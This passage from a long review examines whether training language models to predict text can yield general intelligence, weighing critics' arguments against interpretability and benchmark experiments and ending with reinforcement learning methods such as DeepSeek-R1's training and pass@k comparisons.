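Gwern estimates that people reach a loss of about 0.7, and the gap between the model and people comes from everything the model still gets wrong, including logic, cause and effect, and people's intentions. Like the rare reasoning steps in the last section, these errors add little to the average loss.

Gwern argues that shortcuts improve a model's predictions only up to a point. A network memorises at first because that is easy, but it can't memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, the part of the network that has learned to add predicts better than the part that has memorised examples.

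Gwern also acknowledges that the harder lessons might need more text than exists, or that a model might spend its whole capacity on memorising facts. The argument once felt to Gwern "too much like a magic trick", but GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it had learned to pick up tasks from a prompt. That was good evidence that prediction teaches some general skills, but much weaker evidence about what a larger model would learn from the last few tenths of a bit, which Gwern did not claim to know.

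Matching human performance at text prediction is a poor test of general intelligence. Llama 2's 8.9% compression rate on Wikipedia equals about 0.71 bits per character, nearly the same as Gwern's figure for people, yet few would call that small 2023 model as intelligent as a person. The comparison isn't exact, since the Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive formatting and the model's training data probably included Wikipedia. Still, a model can make up for weak reasoning by storing a huge number of facts and phrases.

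### Form without meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends. They imagine two people on separate desert islands who talk by undersea cable. An intelligent octopus listens in, learns the patterns of their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across either. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2 and got useless answers.

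Today's LLMs give sensible answers to the bear question. The octopus learned only from two people's conversation, while an LLM is trained on many descriptions of bears, sticks and injuries. Relations between words can also reveal relations between things. For example, if a text gives the distances between twenty ports, a reader who has never seen the sea could draw a map of them that is correct except that it might be rotated or mirrored.

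Bender and Koller could reply that the model still has no link from the map to the actual ports. By their definition that may be right, at least for a model trained only on text. But under a definition of AGI based on performance, like that of Morris and colleagues, the missing link matters only if it affects what a system can do. To show that it does, somebody has to name a task that exposes it, and the bear question no longer does. Many current models also learn from images and use software tools, so they no longer fit the premise of training on text alone.

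### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, argues that a system that generates one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. If $e$ is the chance that any token takes the answer off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time.

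The formula holds only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. If a model that has gone off course has a 10% chance at each token of recovering, it will be off course about $0.01/(0.01+0.10)$, or 9%, of the time, however long the answer is. Errors are also not independent, because a model that has misread a question will get many tokens wrong together, while one that has understood it may get nearly all of them right.

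Models do recover from mistakes. In his 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will often notice that its approach is wrong and start again. If models couldn't recover, one that solved half its problems in 10,000 tokens each would have to go wrong less than once in 14,000 tokens. LeCun's argument still applies where a model can't detect its own mistakes, for instance when it has no way to check a fact, but how often that happens has to be measured.

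### Goals and feedback from the world

Sutton told Patel that LLMs start "in the wrong place". He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't change what comes next. He also argues that an LLM has no ground truth, since nothing in a conversation shows which reply was right. Above all, he denies that it has a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change. In his view, an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Its weights also stay the same when something unexpected happens.

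Predicting what people write sometimes requires predicting what happened to them. To predict the next number in a laboratory report, a model has to anticipate the result of the experiment, which the author did not choose. So Sutton's distinction between modelling people and modelling the world is less sharp than he makes it. But text covers the world unevenly, and a model can't choose an experiment to fill a gap in what people have reported. Experiments are needed to determine whether LLMs build world models.

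In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel tries to soften the contrast between imitation and RL by calling imitation a kind of RL with one-token episodes. This doesn't quite work, because an RL agent's action affects what it sees next, while a token predicted in pre-training does not. His argument that pre-training prepares a model for RL is more persuasive. RL has trained LLMs to write working applications and to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those tasks have right and wrong answers, and a network that started from random weights would never have found enough right ones to learn from, which is also why the agents in *Universe* had failed.

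Sutton accepts that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but he considers that a special case. The rules of mathematics are known, so a system can work out the consequences of each step, whereas it has to learn how the physical world responds. He also fears that researchers who start from human knowledge will cling to it too long, as "The Bitter Lesson" describes. That historical pattern need not hold every time. AlphaGo learned from human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero later did better without them.

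Patel concedes that Sutton has found real gaps. Developers use most of an LLM's computing power to run it, and its weights don't change while it runs. RL that gives only a final pass or fail provides about one bit of information per attempt, even though an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, while animals learn from everything they observe along the way.

### The Era of Experience

David Silver and Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is running out of things to learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science. They propose that agents instead learn mainly from their own long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurable effects, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than on people's opinions of an answer. They note that an agent that copied human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical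 events by spirits, and would have had to test those ideas against the world to improve on them.

Their essay builds on the claim in "Reward Is Enough", which Sutton co-wrote, that reward alone could produce intelligence. To collect nuts, for example, a squirrel has to see, remember, plan and deal with rivals. But even if earning a reward requires an ability, an agent may not learn it in any reasonable time, as the flight-booking example shows.

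One of Silver and Sutton's examples also suggests that learning from experience works best when it builds on human data. DeepMind built AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, on a pre-trained language model. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through RL. The example supports the essay's case for learning from experience, but not Sutton's claim that LLMs are the wrong place to begin.

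### A claimed proof of impossibility

Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where they claimed to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples as she likes of how people behave in various situations. She must find a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They argue that any fast method for doing this could also separate data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that can only be guessed. That problem is known to be intractable under standard assumptions, so they conclude that no fast method exists.

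Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The hard cases in such theorems can be almost any pattern that a short program could generate, including patterns that resemble a secret code. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and van Rooij and colleagues did not show that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for which kinds of pattern a given learning system finds easily. His reply seems decisive, because without those additions similar reasoning would count against learning to recognise handwritten digits, which neural networks have done well for decades.

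Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses a different set of theorems to show that generality has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one occurs, and the resources allowed. He also shows that no program could reliably certify every AGI as one. These results are a good reason to distrust sweeping claims, but they do not show that AGI is impossible. Programmers write and test sorting programs even though no program can reliably certify every correct one.

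### Evolution, knowledge and the cognitive core

Sutton contrasts LLMs with children and squirrels, which learn without anyone showing them the right action. Andrej Karpathy finds the comparison misleading because animals are born with a great deal built in. A zebra, for example, can run within minutes of birth. He told Patel that pre-training is "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network its initial abilities, and that RL can follow. He also doubts that people use much RL for problem-solving, as opposed to physical skills.

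Dario Amodei has a similar view. He told Patel that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime, and that learning from a prompt falls between people's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, comparing trillions of training tokens with the words one child hears is unfair, because much of the child's learning happened in advance, through evolution.

Patel objected to the analogy because the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning, while pre-training supplies vast amounts of knowledge. Karpathy answered that during pre-training the network absorbs facts but also develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from a prompt. He suspects that the facts hinder models, because they rely on them and struggle with problems unlike anything on the internet.

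Karpathy wants to keep the "cognitive core", a model with the procedures for thinking but few memorised facts, which would look things up when necessary. He guesses that a billion parameters might be enough in about twenty years. He thinks today's models are larger because most internet text is rubbish and they use much of their capacity to memorise it. Patel suggested that the core could be much smaller than a billion parameters, since small models have improved so quickly. Neither man supports his estimate with a calculation. It is also unclear how far anyone can separate thinking from knowledge, and Karpathy would keep some basic facts in the model.

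### Researchers who have started companies

Three of the critics have founded companies to pursue alternatives.

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build a system that uses RL to discover knowledge from its own experience instead of learning it from human text. His best evidence for this approach is still AlphaZero and AlphaProof, both from his time at DeepMind.

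LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. It is building world models that learn from video and other sensory data. His method, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, so the model avoids computing details such as the movement of leaves. Meta had already applied the method in V-JEPA 2, published in 2025, which was trained on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. V-JEPA 2 could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects. This result supports learning by prediction without text, though the system is a long way from general intelligence.

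Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to work on continual learning, in which an agent keeps updating its weights throughout its life. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they explain the need for this with the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep adjusting to the part it is in. Today's networks lose much of what they have learned when developers update them on one new example at a time. Sutton calls this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and keep adding new random units to test whether they help.

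He and his colleagues published continual backpropagation, a version of the second idea, in *Nature* in 2024. They found that an ordinary network's accuracy on new image tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, and that adding fresh units prevented such a decline. This is solid evidence about a network's ability to keep learning new things, but weaker evidence about whether it forgets old ones. Sutton and Javed describe combining the two ideas as work for the next couple of years. Javed admits that their target, a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, is impossible with current technology.

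None of the three companies appears to have published a test comparing its approach with LLMs on a broad range of tasks.

Sutton's position has also become easier to reconcile with his opponents'. In the Sequoia interview he calls LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimates that fluent language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Javed does not object to any amount of pre-training as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But he thinks developers would have to train new models from scratch with Oak Lab's methods. If such a model were still a transformer that first learned from text, it would arguably support the core claim.

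### Proofs, conjectures and possible tests

| Claim | Status | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A lower loss means better compression | Proved | – |
| An ideal predictor would do nearly as well as the process behind the text | Proved, but no computer can run the predictor | – |
| LLMs learn enough of that process at a feasible scale | Conjecture | Experiments inside networks, and tasks that the training text did not cover |
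| Form alone can't provide meaning | True or false depending on the definition of meaning | A task that no text-only model can learn |
| Errors in long answers multiply | True only if errors are independent and permanent | Accuracy at different lengths, and how often models correct themselves |
| LLMs are the wrong starting point for learning from experience | Conjecture | A contest between agents with and without pre-training, given equal experience |
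| Learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable | Unproved for actual human behaviour | – |
| A small model can think well with few memorised facts | Conjecture | Training such a model and giving it a search tool |

The contest between agents would be the most informative, because Sutton and Patel predict different winners. A fair test of Sutton's view would have to run for a long time in a changing environment and let both agents update their weights, because he expects human knowledge to help at first and get in the way later.

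## Experiments on what models learn from predicting the next token

An LLM could achieve a low loss on familiar text either by learning general procedures or by storing an enormous number of patterns that usually fit. To tell these apart, some researchers train a small network on a world they fully understand, such as a board game, and check whether the network represents that world internally. Others alter a familiar problem so that a stored pattern gives the wrong answer while the general procedure still works.

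### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, but a written record of a game lists only the squares played.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of 20 million random legal Othello games. The network, Othello-GPT, received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the team removed every game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still predicted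 illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from those activations. At the best layer, the probe's error rate in classifying squares as black, white or empty was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

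A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its list of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, so the network could not have been recalling positions from its training games.

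*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler encoding of the board in Othello-GPT, which represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, could read these labels with up to 99.6% accuracy. Adding a single vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board.

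From about the middle of the game, however, the network often worked out the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Othello-GPT probably uses both a board and shortcuts. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a simple probe also succeeded on a one-layer version of the network, so a readable board is weak evidence of elaborate computation.

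### Valid directions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also appeared to contain the taxi's current location.

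But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. The networks also performed poorly when detours were needed. Keyon Vafa told MIT News in 2024 that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

One of the paper's examples shows how a test of single moves can miss such a problem. In this game, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column the same probability contains no information about the board, but its next move is still valid in more than 99% of positions because columns rarely fill up until near the end.

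Vafa and colleagues instead test longer continuations. If two routes end at the same corner, a network with a coherent map should accept the same onward journeys after both, because the streets ahead do not depend on how the taxi arrived. A network that accepts "north, east, south" after one route but rejects it after the other does not treat the corner as a single place. They also test whether the network accepts different journeys from different corners.

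A network can therefore pass the probe test and still fail on detours. The probe shows that the activations carry the taxi's location on routes like those in training. To handle a detour, the network must also update the location correctly after an unusual turn, and then use it as it would after a familiar route. A network that relies on a collection of rules, each of which works for one kind of journey, could pass the probe test without being able to do this.

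Othello-GPT handled forced detours when trained on random games, but not when trained on championship games. Random play reaches strange positions that good players avoid, so a network trained on it has to learn rules that work in any position. However, the amount of data also differed, as the championship version trained on less than a hundredth as many games. The result does fit those from CoinRun, where agents generalised only after training on thousands of levels.

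### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that can predict planets' positions, as Johannes Kepler could, also learns what Isaac Newton used to explain their motion, a force that depends on mass and distance. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained the transformer to predict the planets' positions. It predicted them accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen.

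They then trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had organised its knowledge around masses and distances should have needed only a few examples, since the force follows directly from them:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions and found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

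The same approach works for other domains. The researchers invent a labelling that depends only on the true state, such as a random 0 or 1 for every possible Othello board, and train the network on a few labelled cases. If the network has learned to represent the board state, it should give the same label to two different games that lead to the same board. In Othello, the networks instead tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves, even when the discs differed. The earlier interventions on Othello-GPT could not have revealed this, because Li and colleagues scored them only by whether the next move was legal.

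The orbit result weakens Ilya Sutskever's claim that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality. A long enough record of past positions determines the planet's ellipse, so a network can predict the next position without representing any force. Training rewards any method that predicts well, whether or not it uses Newton's laws.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that more data alone did not fix this failure, which persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, but that changes to the set-up did help. When the network could attend only to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long history, and representations of the force appeared. The original failure therefore had more to do with that training set-up than with transformers in general.

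### Learning a rule from the prompt

In-context learning has a mechanism that researchers can follow step by step, at least in its simplest form. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer, and an induction head is one that continues a repeated sequence. Take the invented text "Vell Marr sang. Vell", with each word as one token:

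1. In an early layer, a head at each position copies in the identity of the token before it. The position of "Marr" now also carries the information that "Vell" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Vell" has a query that matches any position preceded by "Vell".
3. The key at "Marr" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The value at that position raises the probability of "Marr" as the next token.

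This works even if "Vell" and "Marr" never appeared together in the training text, so the model cannot be recalling a stored phrase. The rule is narrow, but it applies to any pair of tokens.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap grew abruptly during the same short period of training in which induction heads formed. One-layer networks, which cannot carry out the two steps an induction head requires, showed no such jump. Removing the heads from small networks greatly reduced in-context learning. For larger networks, the only evidence was that in-context learning improved at the same time as the heads formed.

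Transformers can be trained to work out a rule from numbers in the prompt, which is far harder than copying. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on prompts made of pairs of inputs and outputs. Each prompt used a new random linear function of 20 variables, so the weights could not have stored the answer. The network's predictions for a new input were nearly as accurate as those of least squares, the standard statistical method.

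Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed how this might work in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains networks, adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ and the first guess is $w = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives $w = \eta \sum x_i y_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

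$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

This is a simple form of attention. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys, and the example outputs are the values. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, attention computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. Harder cases need more steps, which further layers can perform.

Karpathy told Patel that LLMs may run a similar small loop inside their layers, though he said nobody knows. The experiments show that transformers can carry out a learning procedure without changing their weights, but these networks were trained only on regression, so training on ordinary text may not produce the same procedure.

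### Multiplication and altered school problems

Someone who knows long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of problems multiplying two three-digit numbers, and almost none multiplying two four-digit numbers. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones.

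The models often got the first and last digits right even when the whole answer was wrong. Those digits are the easiest to get by shortcut. The last digit of 347 × 826, for example, depends only on 7 × 6. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen instead of carrying out the whole procedure.

A later experiment shows that the network's design was not the obstacle. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply by writing out the steps, then gradually removed the steps from its training examples. The network could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. With ordinary training on answers alone, it could not get beyond four digits.

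In 2026 an LLM can get an exact product by writing and running a short program, so the old failure rarely matters in practice. Because the program does the multiplication, a correct answer obtained this way doesn't show whether the network itself has learned a procedure for numbers of any length.

Apple researchers tested language models on school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Many smaller models were less accurate on the new versions, as one would expect if they had seen the original problems in training. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original problems and the new versions.

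The team then added remarks that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Scores fell by 32 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by RL to reason at length.

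The results with changed numbers therefore give little reason to think that the best models of 2024 relied on memorised problems. The irrelevant remarks did expose a weakness. The models treated every number as relevant, which usually works in school problems. A person taking an exam might be misled in the same way, but probably less often. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview suggests that more reasoning helps. Later gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad do not show that the models of 2026 have overcome the weakness, because Olympiad problems rarely include irrelevant facts.

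### Puzzles that get longer

Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles whose length the researchers could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

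Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which they failed completely, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Stating the correct method in the prompt did not help much.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test itself explained some of the failures. The models had to list every move, and long lists exceed the limit on their output. Assuming ten tokens per move and the 64,000-token limit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths are:

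| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Fits within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Barely, with little room to reason |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried wrote it correctly.

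His reply fully explains the failures on the impossible crossings and the tallest towers, but not why models already failed at eight to ten discs, where the list of moves fits easily within the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests to address these objections. Models solved river crossings with over 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages.

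Writing a correct program shows that a model has the general method in some form. Carrying out the method move by move is a separate ability, and it is vulnerable to the compounding errors Yann LeCun described. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself would solve the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) avoided this problem by giving each move to several fresh calls of a small LLM, telling them the strategy, and having them vote. The system completed 20 discs, or 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This supports the part of the core claim that allows additions around an LLM, but people supplied both the method and the division into steps.

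### Intermediate steps in a production model

Most of the networks whose inner workings researchers have examined closely are tiny, but in July 2026 Anthropic published experiments on its own commercial models. It introduced the experiments in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) and reported them in full in Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once.

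The researchers wanted to find concepts that a model is holding but has not written. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer, $h_\ell$, affects the activations at the last layer, $h_{\text{final}}$, where the model chooses a token. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in each one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

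$J_\ell$ gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. The J-space is the part of the activations built from a few of these directions. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the model had only stored each question with its answer, changing an unwritten intermediate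 step would not have had this effect.

Swapping France for China could also change the model's answer about the capital, the language or the continent, depending on the question. Several procedures therefore use the same representation, as one would expect of a general mechanism. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

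When Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, the values 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the J-space one after another in successive layers. This is a real but very short sequence of steps inside the network. The models that Dziri and colleagues tested seemed to lack such a sequence for longer calculations.

Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" there, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions across many layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but its scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell less when it could write down its working. The model seems to use both general procedures and automatic pattern-matching, and a high exam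 score can come largely from pattern-matching.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear, so outside checks matter. It invited some, which were published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but he does not accept every detail of the paper's account.

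Nanda considered a simpler explanation for the two-step results, which is that the directions for France and Paris might share a general "Frenchness", so that swapping the country partly swaps the answer too. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence against this explanation: swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. But on some prompts in Nanda's replication, the two swaps were about equally effective.

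The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues also cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space or explain how a concept enters it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache add that the models lack a lasting memory of events.

### From small networks to frontier models

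Results on small networks are most useful for showing what is possible. Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce an internal model of a situation, while the taxi and orbit networks predicted accurately without forming a good one. None of these results shows how often LLMs form good internal models.

Size alone does not seem to be the main difference. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they too had learned the layout of the board. The models represented it in similar ways, and these representations could be matched to the real board with up to 99% accuracy. But the models had trained on thousands of Othello games, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well an LLM tracks a situation it has only read about.

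The small networks' failures are a poor guide to how frontier models will do on well-documented subjects, because frontier models are trained in a fundamentally different way. The taxi network was trained only on directions, and the orbit network had to discover gravity. An LLM's training data includes street names, descriptions of neighbourhoods and accounts of people getting lost, and it contains Newton's formula thousands of times. Frontier models also go through RL for reasoning, which rewards long answers that turn out to be correct and which none of the small networks had.

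The taxi results are a better warning about subjects that people have rarely written about, where a frontier model's position is closer to that of the taxi network. The workspace experiments do not cover that case, since spiders, France and simple arithmetic are common in the training text. A researcher could cover it with the detour test by describing an invented city to a frontier model, checking that the model's directions are valid, and then closing some of the streets and testing it again.

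## Reinforcement learning on top of language models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an LLM trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The full version, o1, followed in December. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable performance, and described its training in detail.

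RL from human feedback had already taught LLMs to give answers that people liked. The new models were rewarded for correct answers, as game-playing agents had been rewarded for winning. What this second stage of training contributes matters for the core claim. If RL only draws out abilities that the model gained in pre-training, by predicting text, then what people have written may limit how far RL can go. If RL instead adds abilities, an LLM could be the starting point for learning things that nobody has written down.

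### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. It used no human-written examples of reasoning. As Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first. It draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers differ.
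2. A program checks every answer. It compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs computer code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the right layout, which the example below ignores.)
3. The program compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

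4. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with a limit on each change like the one in PPO.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

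R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model also began to reason at much greater length, check its work and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the layout. Its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

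R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training on general requests. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, with a reliable check at the end and no human solutions to imitate. But it started from a network trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, rather than from random weights as AlphaZero did. It also had no tree search to improve on the network's choices, so training could only reinforce outputs the network happened to generate. Self-play gave AlphaZero a stronger opponent as it improved, whereas R1-Zero worked through a fixed set of questions.

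### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL had taught models to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

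$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Take an invented base model that solves every problem 5% of the time. After RL, it solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and the rest never:

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model can solve problems that the trained model no longer can, and it overtakes the trained model after 18 attempts.

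Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with base models of up to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, the score at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score at 256 attempts steadily fell.

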